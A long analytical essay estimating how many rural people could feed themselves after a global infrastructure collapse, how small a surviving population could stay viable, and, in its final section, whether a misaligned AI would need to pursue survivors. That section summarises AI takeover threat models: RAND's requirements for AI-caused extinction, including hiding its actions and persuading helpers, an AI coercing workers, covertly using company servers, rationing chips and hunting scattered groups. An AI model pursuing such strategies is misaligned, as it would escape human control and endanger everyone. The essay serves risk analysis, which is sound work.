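Adding up the largest groups gives far too many people, because some are counted more than once. About 2.1 billion people live on small farms and 360 million on farms of 2 to 50 hectares. Up to 500 million are pastoralists, 492 million depend at least partly on small-scale fishing, and 1.3 million belong to foraging peoples. The sum is 3.45 billion, slightly more than the world's whole rural population by national definitions, even though that population also includes landless laborers, teachers and shopkeepers. A family in Myanmar with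 a rice field, two buffaloes and a fish trap could be counted three times.

For two groups, the correction is simple:

people in either group = farmers + fishers − people who are both

Nobody has measured the last number worldwide. The estimate below instead classifies each household by the source of most of its calories, so nearly all fishing families count as farmers, as do herders who live mainly from crops. That leaves 20 million to 140 million other herders. The low figure is close to the lowest published count of pastoralists, and the high figure is about the number of people the world's herds could support.

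The farm population then comes to between 2.1 and 2.8 billion, including 450 million on small farms in China. People on farms of 2 to 50 hectares have more land, but many need tractors to work it, so they count the same as people on small farms outside China.

### Why the pass rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose 50% of a population grows enough food, 70% could maintain its yields without industrial inputs, and 80% has water without the grid. Multiplying these shares gives 28% who meet all three conditions, which is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that households with enough food are as likely as others to have water. The true share could be as high as 50%, if everyone with enough food also meets the other two conditions, or as low as zero, if the 50% without enough food, the 30% whose yields would fall and the 20% without water are all different people and so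 make up the whole population.

Data from Fedele and colleagues show that such traits can cluster strongly. On average, 40% of people in the tropics live from farming, fishing or forestry, 36% have floors of natural material, 55% cook with wood or similar fuels, and 22% drink from natural sources. If these were independent, about 15% of people would meet at least three of the four needs from nature, half the actual share. About 70 million people across the tropics would meet all four this way, but Africa alone has 249 million who do.

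People who pass one of the tests for yields, water and cooking tend to pass the others, especially remote African farmers. Passing these tests probably does not make people more likely to have enough food, since many of those farmers have too little land.

The estimate avoids this problem by applying each share only to people who meet the earlier conditions. If 40% of households have enough food, and three-quarters of those have water, then 30% have both, however food and water are correlated. No survey reports how many of the households with enough food could also get water without the grid, so that share has to be a guess.

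### How a smaller harvest changes the count

When yields fall, the households that drop out first are those that only just had enough. How many drop out depends on how widely self-sufficiency ratios vary. Giller and colleagues report both the median household's food production and the share of households that produced enough, which together give a rough measure of the spread. In northern Ghana, the median household produced 813 kcal a day per adult man, against a need of 2,500, and 11% produced enough. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is

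ln(2,500 ÷ 813) ÷ 1.23 ≈ 0.9

because the top 11% of a bell curve begins 1.23 standard deviations above the middle. The Tanzanian and Malawian sites give about 1.2 and the Ethiopian one 1.6. The estimate uses 1.15 everywhere. With that spread, a 45% fall in yields reduces the share of households with enough food from 40% to 22%, or from 80% to 63%.

Survey errors probably make the ratios look more varied than they are. If the true spread is narrower, more households are close to the threshold, and the same loss of yield would push more of them below it.

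### Low, middle and high cases

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on small farms in China | 450 million | 450 million | 450 million | FAO's farm count, at three people per farm |
| People on farms elsewhere, up to 50 hectares | 1.67 billion | 2.01 billion | 2.35 billion | FAO (low); Erenstein and colleagues (high) |
| Chinese farm households that grow enough today | 60% | 80% | 90% | Guess, based on yields from Christiaensen |
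| Other farm households that grow enough today | 25% | 40% | 50% | Giller and colleagues (low); Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik (high) |
| Food lost in the first year | 30% | 15% | 0% | Moersdorf and colleagues (low); harvest still unsold (high) |
| Yield lost after several years | 60% | 45% | 30% | Preindustrial yields (low); nitrogen budget (middle); Moersdorf and colleagues (high) |
| Herders, fishers and foragers with enough food | 10 million | 30 million | 110 million | Herd sizes in the Hawd; small-scale catch without most engines |
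| Share of people with enough food who can also get water and process their staples | 55% | 75% | 95% | WHO and UNICEF water data, plus a guess about backup sources |
| Share who get through five years of ordinary bad harvests | 59% | 80% | 95% | One harvest in ten fails |

About 40% of rural people already drink from sources that need no power. The low case assumes that 25% of the others have an old well or a stream within reach, the middle case about 60%, and the high case about 90%. Cooking and grinding hardly affect these shares, since most families could go back to wood and a mortar if they had the time.

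If one harvest in ten fails, 59% of districts get through five years without a failure. In the low case, everybody in the other districts can no longer feed themselves. In the middle case, about half of those people manage on stored food, animals or help from neighbors.

For the first year, the middle case works out as

(450 million × 76%) + (2,010 million × 35%) + 30 million ≈ 1.07 billion people with enough food

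and 75% of them, or about 800 million, also have water and a way to process their staples. After several years, it is

(450 million × 63%) + (2,010 million × 22%) + 30 million ≈ 755 million people with enough food

Multiplying by 75% for water and processing and by 80% for bad harvests leaves about 450 million.

Far fewer people already live without industrial inputs or bought food. In the African surveys that Waha and colleagues used, 12% to 27% of farm households did without bought food, and only 29% did even in the best group, with two or three kinds of crop or animal per hectare. About 380 million people live on small farms in sub-Saharan Africa, and around two-thirds of farm households there use no synthetic fertilizer. With 20% as the food share, that gives

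380 million × 20% × 2/3 ≈ 50 million people

The two shares are not really independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 76 million. A similar calculation gives about 40 million more people in Asia outside China, where perhaps a fifth of the land gets no fertilizer. Herders add perhaps 10 million.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who live this way now | 30 million | 100 million | 250 million |
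| People who could eat enough in the first year | 270 million | 800 million | 1.6 billion |
| People who could still do so after several years | 85 million | 450 million | 1.2 billion |

The high estimate of how many people live this way now is the number of Africans who meet all four needs from nature in Fedele and colleagues' data. It assumes that all of them also grow enough food.

After several years, about 5% of today's population could feed itself in the middle case, with a range of 1% to 15%. The ends of that range require the assumptions to be all pessimistic or all optimistic. If the errors in the assumptions are independent, some would cancel out, and the likely range would narrow to roughly 200 to 700 million people.

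### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. Each result is the number of people who could still eat enough after several years. With every assumption at its middle value, that number is 450 million.

| Assumption changed | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Households that grow enough today | 265 million | 590 million |
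| Water and processing | 330 million | 575 million |
| Yield lost after several years | 335 million | 555 million |
| Bad harvests | 335 million | 535 million |
| People on farms outside China | 405 million | 495 million |
| Herders, fishers and foragers | 440 million | 500 million |

The estimate depends most on the share of households that grow enough to feed themselves today, and there is little evidence on that share. About a billion people live on small farms in Asia outside China, but the figures for them come largely from older surveys in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam. A good survey of whole harvests in India would improve the estimate more than another count of the world's farms.

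The middle value has some support from FAO's finding that farms under 2 hectares grow nearly 60% of the food in low- and lower-middle-income countries. If perhaps 40% of the people there live on these farms, they grow about 1.5 times as much food per person as their countries' average. Most of these farms could still fall short of their own needs. In the middle case, the median farm household outside China grows only 75% of what it needs, but a minority with large harvests raises the average to about 145%.

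The overlap between people with enough food and people with water could affect the estimate even more than the share of households that grow enough. In the middle case, 29% of farm people still have enough food after several years. If 75% of all farm people have water, between 4% and 29% have both, or about 110 million to 720 million people. The low end is hard to believe because it would require nearly everyone without water to have enough food.

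The estimate also assumes that households keep their own food, but many would take in relatives from the city. If every farm household took in one newcomer for every four members, and the newcomers added nothing to the harvest, each household's ratio would fall by a fifth. About 370 million of the original rural people would still eat enough, along with about 90 million newcomers, so the total number fed would hardly change. In practice, villages near large cities would take in far more people than remote ones, and many would run out of food.

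A much more optimistic estimate comes from *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, a modeling study on the website of ALLFED, which researches how to feed people after catastrophes. The study concludes that humanity could feed itself without industry by eating crops now used for animal feed and biofuel, wasting less, planting many more legumes, and burning wood from landfills for energy, phosphorus and potassium. If people also fished from sailing boats, expanded farmland and extracted calories from crop residues, they could produce several times the food the world needs.

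The two results are compatible because they assume different levels of organization. The study adds up what people could produce if they organized quickly on a very large scale, while the 450 million are people who would have enough without any organization beyond their village. The number of people actually fed would depend on how much cooperation survived and how far people could move food without trucks.

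### Farmers who are already hungry

About 645 million people went hungry in 2025, according to FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). That is more than the 450 million who could still feed themselves after several years of collapse. Of the hungry, 309 million were in Africa, a fifth of the population there, and 292 million were in Asia, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026). More than half of Africans had to eat less or worse food at some point in the year. Such food insecurity is more common in the countryside, where food is grown, than in cities.

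Many hungry people are therefore farmers. Woodhill and colleagues report that a large majority of undernourished people in low- and middle-income countries are rural. If 70% of the world's hungry people live in the countryside, and 60% of those belong to farm households, the number of hungry people on farms is

645 million × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 270 million

These people are short of food even though they can sell their crops and buy grain from elsewhere. Few of them would pass the food test in a collapse, even if they use very little fertilizer.

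In the middle case, about 1.3 billion people live on farms that don't grow enough to feed the household today. If 270 million of them are hungry, the other billion buy the rest of their food with wages, money from relatives or income from crops such as cotton. One billion is somewhat too high, because FAO's threshold for hunger is lower than the 2,100 kcal a day used here. Still, a collapse would cut off the bought food that now keeps most of these people from going hungry.

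A family can survive with a ratio below 1, as hungry people do today. If three-quarters of full rations, or about 1,575 kcal a day, were enough to survive, the middle case after several years would rise from 450 million to about 570 million people. Adults can live on that for a long time if they lose weight and do less. But these families would be digging by hand and hauling water, and many of their children would die of infections that well-fed children survive.

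## How few survivors could keep the species going

An infrastructure collapse could kill nearly everyone and still leave far more people than the species needs. Even the low estimate of how many could feed themselves after several years, 85 million, is about 1% of today's population. Extinction is several steps further down:

| Share of people who die | Survivors out of 8 billion | Number of groups of 1,000 |
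|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 80,000 |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 8,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 800 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | 80 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 8 |

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated in an interview that a farming population could grow tenfold in about 240 years (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). That implies growth of almost 1% a year, which is optimistic. Early farming populations grew by less than 0.1% a year on average, and at 0.1% a tenfold increase takes 2,300 years. A small group could therefore stay small and at risk for a long time.

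### What makes a population viable

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a given chance of surviving for a given time. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses a 99% chance of lasting 100 years. The ecologist Corey Bradshaw, in ConservationBytes' *We’re sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014), suggests a risk of extinction below 1% over 40 generations, or about 1,000 years for humans. A group that only just met the 100-year standard each century would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of lasting 1,000 years.

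Inbreeding is one danger for a small population. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that do little damage unless a child inherits the same one from both parents, which happens more often when the parents are related. Under conservation biologists' 50/500 rule of thumb, a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt. Effective size is smaller than the head count because some members are too old or too closely related to breed, and others leave few children. With a head count five to ten times the effective size, the rule gives 250 to 500 people for the first goal and 2,500 to 5,000 for the second, according to ConservationBytes' *Why populations can't be saved by a single breeding pair* (2018).

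A standard formula shows how fast inbreeding builds up:

inbreeding = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ (2 × effective size))^generations

At an effective size of 50, inbreeding reaches 9.6% after ten generations, more than the 6.25% in a child of first cousins. At 500, it reaches only 1%. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?*, warn that researchers often confuse the two numbers. The 500 threshold concerns long-term adaptation, so falling below it doesn't mean a group is about to die out.

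*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a paper modelling Neanderthal extinction, supports a low threshold for survival when inbreeding is the only threat considered. When inbreeding was as harmful as it is in modern humans, starting groups of 50 were at risk of extinction, but groups of 100 or more almost never were. However, the researchers ran each scenario only ten times, and ten runs would miss a 5% risk of extinction more often than not.

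Chance is the other danger in a very small group. If a band has ten children, there is a 34% chance that at least seven are the same sex, which leaves some without partners. Among 100 children, the chance of at least 70 being the same sex is below one in 10,000. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) simulated family lines that each began with a single couple, and found that women need an average of 2.7 children, rather than the usual 2.1, for a line to avoid certain extinction. Having more girls than boys lowers the threshold.

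"Certain" seems too strong, since six of the 100 simulated lines with 2.1 children per woman survived and kept growing. At that rate, 50 couples would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) of at least one line lasting. Child deaths would matter more, because where only 60% of children survive to have their own, women need about 3.3 each just to keep the population steady.

### Estimates for humans

Several of the published human estimates come from designs for starships, whose crews would get no newcomers for centuries. *World ships* (2020) compares them.

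| Estimate | People needed | What it models |
|---|---|---|
| John Moore, anthropologist | 80–150 | Age, sex, and the chances of marrying and dying |
| Frédéric Marin and C. Beluffi, physicists | 98 | The same, with rules about who may have children together |
| William Gardner-O'Kearny's simulation | About 2,000 | Chance births and deaths over a few centuries |
| Cameron Smith, anthropologist | 14,000–44,000 | Genetic variety, plus a catastrophe on the way |

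Marin simulated a crew of Moore's size in *HERITAGE* (2017). After 200 years, the crew had shrunk to about a third of its original size, and inbreeding had made a fifth of those left genetically unhealthy. Marin and Beluffi got a much better result in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) by preventing inbreeding and adjusting births to the space on board. They call their minimum crew of 98 a lower limit. It leaves out mutation and the random loss of gene variants, and survivors of a collapse would be unlikely to let others choose their partners.

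Smith's range is probably too high for Earth because a village hit by disaster, unlike a ship, can move or take in people from the next valley. Moore's range is too low because it draws on bands of hunter-gatherers, who always found some of their partners in other bands.

An estimate for a real migration falls in between. Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* that 1,300 to 1,550 people had to settle ice-age Australia and New Guinea to keep the risk of extinction at about 10% or less. They could have arrived all at once or in groups of at least 130 over 700 to 900 years. Their descendants could have filled the continent in under 5,000 years, according to *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*.

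American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports that computer models of 1,198 other species gave broadly similar numbers, about 500 individuals to prevent inbreeding and 5,000 for long-term survival. A few hundred people might therefore be enough with some luck, but a few thousand would be much safer.

### Small groups in the past

Some much smaller groups have survived. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with about 18 Polynesians. Within ten years, all but one of the men were dead, most of them murdered, but by 1856 the island had 193 inhabitants. The roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly.

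These examples are biased toward success, because groups that died out left no descendants to study. Polynesian settlers had vanished from Pitcairn before the mutineers came. The Norse colony in Greenland, with perhaps 2,000 people, disappeared in the fifteenth century after more than 400 years. Small groups can also lose skills when too few people learn them. Rodriguez cites Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats and were stranded.

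Genetic evidence for past bottlenecks, periods when a population was very small, is mixed. *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* estimates that the ancestors of Papua New Guineans shrank to an effective size of about 674 after leaving Africa. At five to ten people for each effective one, that is 3,400 to 6,700 people. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) concluded from 3,154 modern genomes that human ancestors numbered about 1,280 breeding individuals for some 117,000 years, starting around 930,000 years ago. If that is right, a population of several thousand could last for more than 100,000 years.

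But *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model without the bottleneck fits the data better. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* also notes that human fossils from the period have been found in many parts of the world. The bottleneck is too doubtful to be strong evidence of how few survivors could keep the species going.

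### Rodriguez's argument

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez argued that a collapse of civilization would probably not lead directly to extinction. She considered three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to end the species within about a generation.

| Catastrophe | Survivors at first | Survivors she expects later | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 50%, with no damage to infrastructure | 4 billion | Tens or hundreds of millions | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
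| Nuclear war and a cold, dark climate kill 90% | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| Nuclear and biological war kills 99.99% | 800,000 | Tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

In one sentence about the last case she writes "fairly likely" instead, but this is evidently a slip, since she writes "unlikely" in both her summary and conclusion. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

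Much of her argument is that survivors would have time to learn, because the fewer there are, the longer the leftover food, tools and fuel would last each of them. Many would also already be farmers. She also argues that small bands could find one another. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the land, neighboring bands would be about 40 km apart. Groups of 1,000 would be about 400 km apart, but would need each other less. She spent only about an hour researching this question and describes the post as a first step.

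Her calculation on separate groups is the heart of the argument. If each group's fate is independent of the others,

chance that all groups die out = (chance that one group dies out)^number of groups

For the 800,000 survivors in her third case, this gives:

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,600 |
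| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

These match the figures in Rodriguez's post, apart from rounding. The second and third rows show that raising each group's assumed risk from 90% to 99% makes extinction about 2,000 times more likely. Rodriguez considers 90% the most anyone should assume for a group of 10,000, but no data establish the true risk.

### Replies to the post

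Some commenters found Rodriguez too pessimistic. One argued that a pandemic killing half of humanity would not cause a collapse, because the survivors would have twice as much farmland, fuel and stored food per person. The commenter also expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of bioweapon and billions of drones that hunt down survivors.

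Others thought she was too confident. She lists David Denkenberger, the director of ALLFED, among the experts who expect humanity to survive even if the sky darkens, but a commenter replying to that passage called extinction a "non-negligible probability". Another commenter worried that people would stop cooperating beyond groups of about 100, and that hungry hunters would wipe out the animals they needed. The same commenter added that if there were too little food and everyone shared it equally, everyone would starve.

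A third objection is that Rodriguez calculates the chance of extinction in her first case from 4 billion survivors, although she expects fighting over supplies to leave only 10 to 100 million. If each group of 10 million has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is 1.8% with 4 billion survivors (400 groups) but 95% with 50 million (five groups). Her conclusion still holds if, as she believes, large groups are much less likely to die out than that.

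Survivors might also get hold of the remaining weapons before they had stable governments. Rodriguez thinks people who can barely feed themselves could not use nuclear weapons, but a commenter pointed out that this would hold only until they recovered.

### When groups fail together

All these calculations assume that groups die out independently of one another. Rodriguez says her figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked, but she considers independence a fairly safe assumption for small, scattered groups.

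A simple example shows how much a link can matter. Suppose there are 80 groups and two possible states of the world. In nine cases out of ten, conditions are ordinary and each group has an 89% chance of dying out. In the tenth, the climate fails everywhere and each has a 99% chance. The average risk for a group is still 90%:

0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 99% = 90%

But the chance that all of them die is

0.9 × 0.89⁸⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 4.5%

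This is about 200 times the 0.02% for independent groups, and nearly all of it comes from the failed climate. The table also includes a case where a shared cause kills every group, with each group's average risk again at 90%.

| | 80 groups | 800 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 10% chance of a shared cause that raises each group's risk to 99% | 4.5% | 0.003% |
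| 10% chance of a shared cause that kills every group | 10% | 10% |

Having more groups helps a great deal if some can escape the shared cause, but not at all if none can.

Rodriguez answers that catastrophes have uneven effects. In the interview, she grants that a severe and completely uniform catastrophe would kill everyone, but says that if anyone survives, it must have spared some places more than others. A nuclear winter, for example, might cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern by 5 to 10°C. This unevenness is a good reason to expect survivors, but a weaker reason to expect that what later happens to one group won't also happen to the others. If the only survivors were in Australia and New Zealand, the same drought or epidemic could reach many of them. Rodriguez accepts that extinction would be more plausible if all the survivors were in one small area.

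Natural disasters that reach everyone seem to be rare. If they had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our species would have had only a 5% chance of lasting the roughly 300,000 years it has existed. That record doesn't cover human-made dangers or several disasters at once. Researchers who study extinction generally think a single pandemic or nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone, and they worry more about combinations of disasters.

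Distance would protect groups from many diseases once travel stopped, unless a pathogen with a long incubation period had infected them all before anyone fell ill. Mirror bacteria, synthetic microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, might reach even isolated groups by spreading through the environment. They could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and in 2024 biologists called for a halt to work toward creating them.

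A deliberate pursuer would be different, because it could keep looking for the groups it had missed. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of finding and killing any given group, and no new groups form. After 50 years, each group has only a 0.5% chance of still being alive, and the chance that all 80 are dead is 66%. After 100 years, it is 99.8%. Even if the groups' fates were independent each year, they would almost certainly all die within a century unless they could hide better, fight back or form new groups faster than the pursuer found existing ones.

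## Whether a misaligned AI would have to reach the survivors

Researchers disagree about whether a misaligned AI would need to pursue scattered survivors and whether it could keep running long enough to do so.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025 and written by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. It does not count catastrophes that leave survivors. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

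RAND examined three threats. The verdicts in the table come from passages of its report that appear in The Sociable's article *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
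| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities would cut themselves off | Likelihood unknown, but impossible to rule out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | An AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

Dispersal protects people much better from warheads and disease than from a hotter atmosphere. A warhead has to land somewhere and a disease has to travel, but a hotter atmosphere affects people wherever they live. Of the three threats, it also came closest to refuting the hypothesis.

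Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone. Other researchers take nuclear war more seriously as a threat to the species. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that counts both dangers as extinction threats this century but rates each as unlikely.

According to RAND, an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

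1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last requirement arises because people are dispersed. Some would still be alive after society began to collapse, so the AI would have to take further action against them when nobody was left to run its power stations. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

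### Applying RAND's reasoning to an infrastructure collapse

RAND did not examine an infrastructure collapse as a separate threat, but its conclusion about nuclear war is a rough guide. A full nuclear war would destroy much of the world's infrastructure and also darken the sky, so if some people would survive it, more should survive the loss of infrastructure alone. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear war might leave the grid working in Argentina or New Zealand, while the collapse assumed here reaches every country.

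Even the low estimate of how many people could feed themselves after several years of collapse is 85 million, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't count failed infrastructure as an existential catastrophe in itself, but they describe two ways AI could bring down many services at once. Services that share a component could fail from the same weakness, or one service's failure could spread to others that depend on it.

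A later attack or disaster could still kill people who survived a collapse. RAND's researchers accept that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

But a collapse would also hurt the AI. In RAND's pandemic scenario, so many people die that "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down." An AI that instead caused an infrastructure collapse would lose its electricity at the start, while most of its potential opponents were still alive.

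### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in Amsterdam, replied that RAND had asked how hard it is to kill everyone when it should have asked how hard it is to take control. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. They use enough force to make resistance look hopeless. The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered:

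1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

Once in control, an AI could bring about extinction by any means and over any period. According to a follow-up comment defending the reply, the AI would be in no hurry, since it might have billions of years. On this view, dispersal gives people more time but does not make them safe.

Conquest is harder than the Rotterdam figure suggests. When the Dutch surrendered on the fifth day of the invasion, more than 2,000 of their soldiers had been killed and German troops held much of the country. The occupiers then ruled largely through Dutch officials, police and ration cards. An infrastructure collapse would destroy most such means of control. A farmer with no phone, bank account or grid connection is hard to watch or give orders to, so an AI that sought to rule people would have good reason to keep the power on.

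One critic of the Observatory answered that RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could cause extinction, and that switching to loss of control unfairly changes the question. The critic also asked for a concrete example of a strategy that would succeed where the three threats RAND examined would fail. That is a fair defense of RAND's question, but it doesn't answer another of the Observatory's objections, that RAND gives no reason why a very capable AI would keep to those three threats. RAND's conclusions about them are weak evidence about any other threat, though nobody can assess another threat unless its proponents describe it.

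Much of the dispute depends on the time period considered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction for a fixed number of years is different from avoiding it permanently, and that a probability means little without a clear time span. RAND mostly considers whether a particular attack could cause extinction, while the Observatory considers what an AI could do with unlimited time. Both could be right, and RAND's fourth requirement already allows for later attacks on survivors.

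The value of the extra time depends on how long the AI lasts. If it has a 10% chance each year of breaking down for good, the chance that it is still running after 50 years is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so people who stayed out of its way that long would almost certainly outlive it. If the yearly chance is 1%, the AI has a 61% chance of still running after 50 years.

### What the AI would lose with the grid

If a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's, it would probably doom itself too, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. People run the power plants and make the replacement parts. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on by working together.

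An infrastructure collapse would be even worse for the AI, because it would lose machines as well as people. Backup generators at a data center usually have fuel for a few days at most. A data center with its own solar panels would last longer, but like a village's solar pump, it would stop once an irreplaceable part burned out.

AI Impacts considers several ways around this:

- An AI might work out how to run the supply chain alone. It would be gambling its future on untested skills unless it practiced first, and people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying.
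- It might force or persuade skilled workers to help. But it would need the cooperation of a great many of them, in many countries.
- It might not care about its own survival. In that case it probably has no long-term goals, and the usual argument for why an AI would seize power becomes weaker too.

A commenter objects that the article exaggerates the difficulties by overlooking partial solutions. The commenter thinks an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the useful question is how long.

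An AI could partly solve this problem by rationing its chips. Suppose it controls 100,000 processors but can run on 1,000 at a time, and each lasts six years in use. If the spares didn't degrade in storage, it would have enough for 600 years. Its pumps, wiring and cooling would fail long before then, so chips might not be the tightest limit for an AI willing to keep running on so few. An AI that needed millions of processors would have much more difficulty.

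### When an AI could do without people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build and repair power plants. In January 2026 she wrote that such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. She thinks AI systems that killed every human before reaching this point would also destroy themselves.

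Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at under 10% and gives a median of 50 years. He argues that robots are still much worse than human hands at delicate work, and that a robot has to run for years without returning to the factory. Sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them, but six years later they still hadn't.

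Lee also thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on these workers' unwritten knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn much faster by trial and error. She thinks software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so better AI would make them far more useful.

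Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute it. No one has counted them, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps coerce or persuade enough people to help. Lee doubts that it will fall that far while any human labor is needed, because the remaining jobs, such as working a mine in Chile, have to be done in many different places.

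AI would probably become self-sufficient gradually. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation for any industry. At "adequacy," machines can barely keep production going without people, and output drops catastrophically. At "parity," losing the people would slow the industry less than losing the AI. At "supremacy," output would rise if the people left. Farming hasn't reached even the first stage, because every tractor would sit idle without people.

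An example shows how little adequacy would give an AI. Suppose the world has 60 million AI processors and makes 20 million a year, and losing every human cuts production by 99%. At six years per processor, the factories could maintain

20 million × 0.01 × 6 = 1.2 million processors

or 2% of the original number. The AI population would survive, but a much smaller one would be left, and a few bad breakdowns could finish it.

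Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency assumes that the people die and the machines stay intact. In an infrastructure collapse, power lines, fuel supplies and freight routes fail too. Even a self-sufficient AI would badly harm itself by causing such a collapse, unless it had power and factories that survived.

| The AI's position when infrastructure collapses | What the AI loses | What rural survivors face |
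|---|---|---|
| It relies on tens of millions of people and the public grid | Its power within days, and any new chips for decades | Hunger, thirst and disease |
| It has its own power supply and a few thousand human helpers | Most growth, and repairs that its helpers can't do | The same, and perhaps pursuit while its machines last |
| It can maintain and expand its own industry away from the grid | Little | The same, and perhaps an AI that never wears out |

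In the first row, the AI destroys itself along with the cities, so it can't pursue rural people. An AI with long-term goals would have strong reasons to avoid such a collapse, but one could still happen through miscalculation or because people used AI to attack each other's grids. The danger from an AI that survives and keeps pursuing people is greatest in the third row, where the AI has the least need to attack the grid.

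### Surviving without control

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, that AI systems no more capable than humans could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone because there would be so many of them. He estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could also run several hundred million copies of it, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply.

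Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need property where people couldn't switch off their servers. They might get it through human allies, or by using a company's servers for something else while appearing to do their normal work. They could then build up factories and military equipment.

Subsistence farmers would hardly matter in that struggle. Even hundreds of millions of them could do little against a guarded data center on another continent. The people able to stop an AI are mostly engineers, soldiers and officials, who depend on the grid. But the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need a working economy at least as much as their opponents do, because a collapse would switch off most of their several hundred million copies.

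If an AI kept its own power and industry through a collapse, humanity could survive and still lose control of its future. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of human influence as separate outcomes, and warn that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. Suppose that after such a collapse people have a 99% chance of avoiding extinction but only a 40% chance of keeping or regaining control. Because people must survive to have control, the chance of avoiding both extinction and permanent loss of control is 40%. It would still be 40% if making the scattered survivors safer raised their chance of avoiding extinction to 99.9%.

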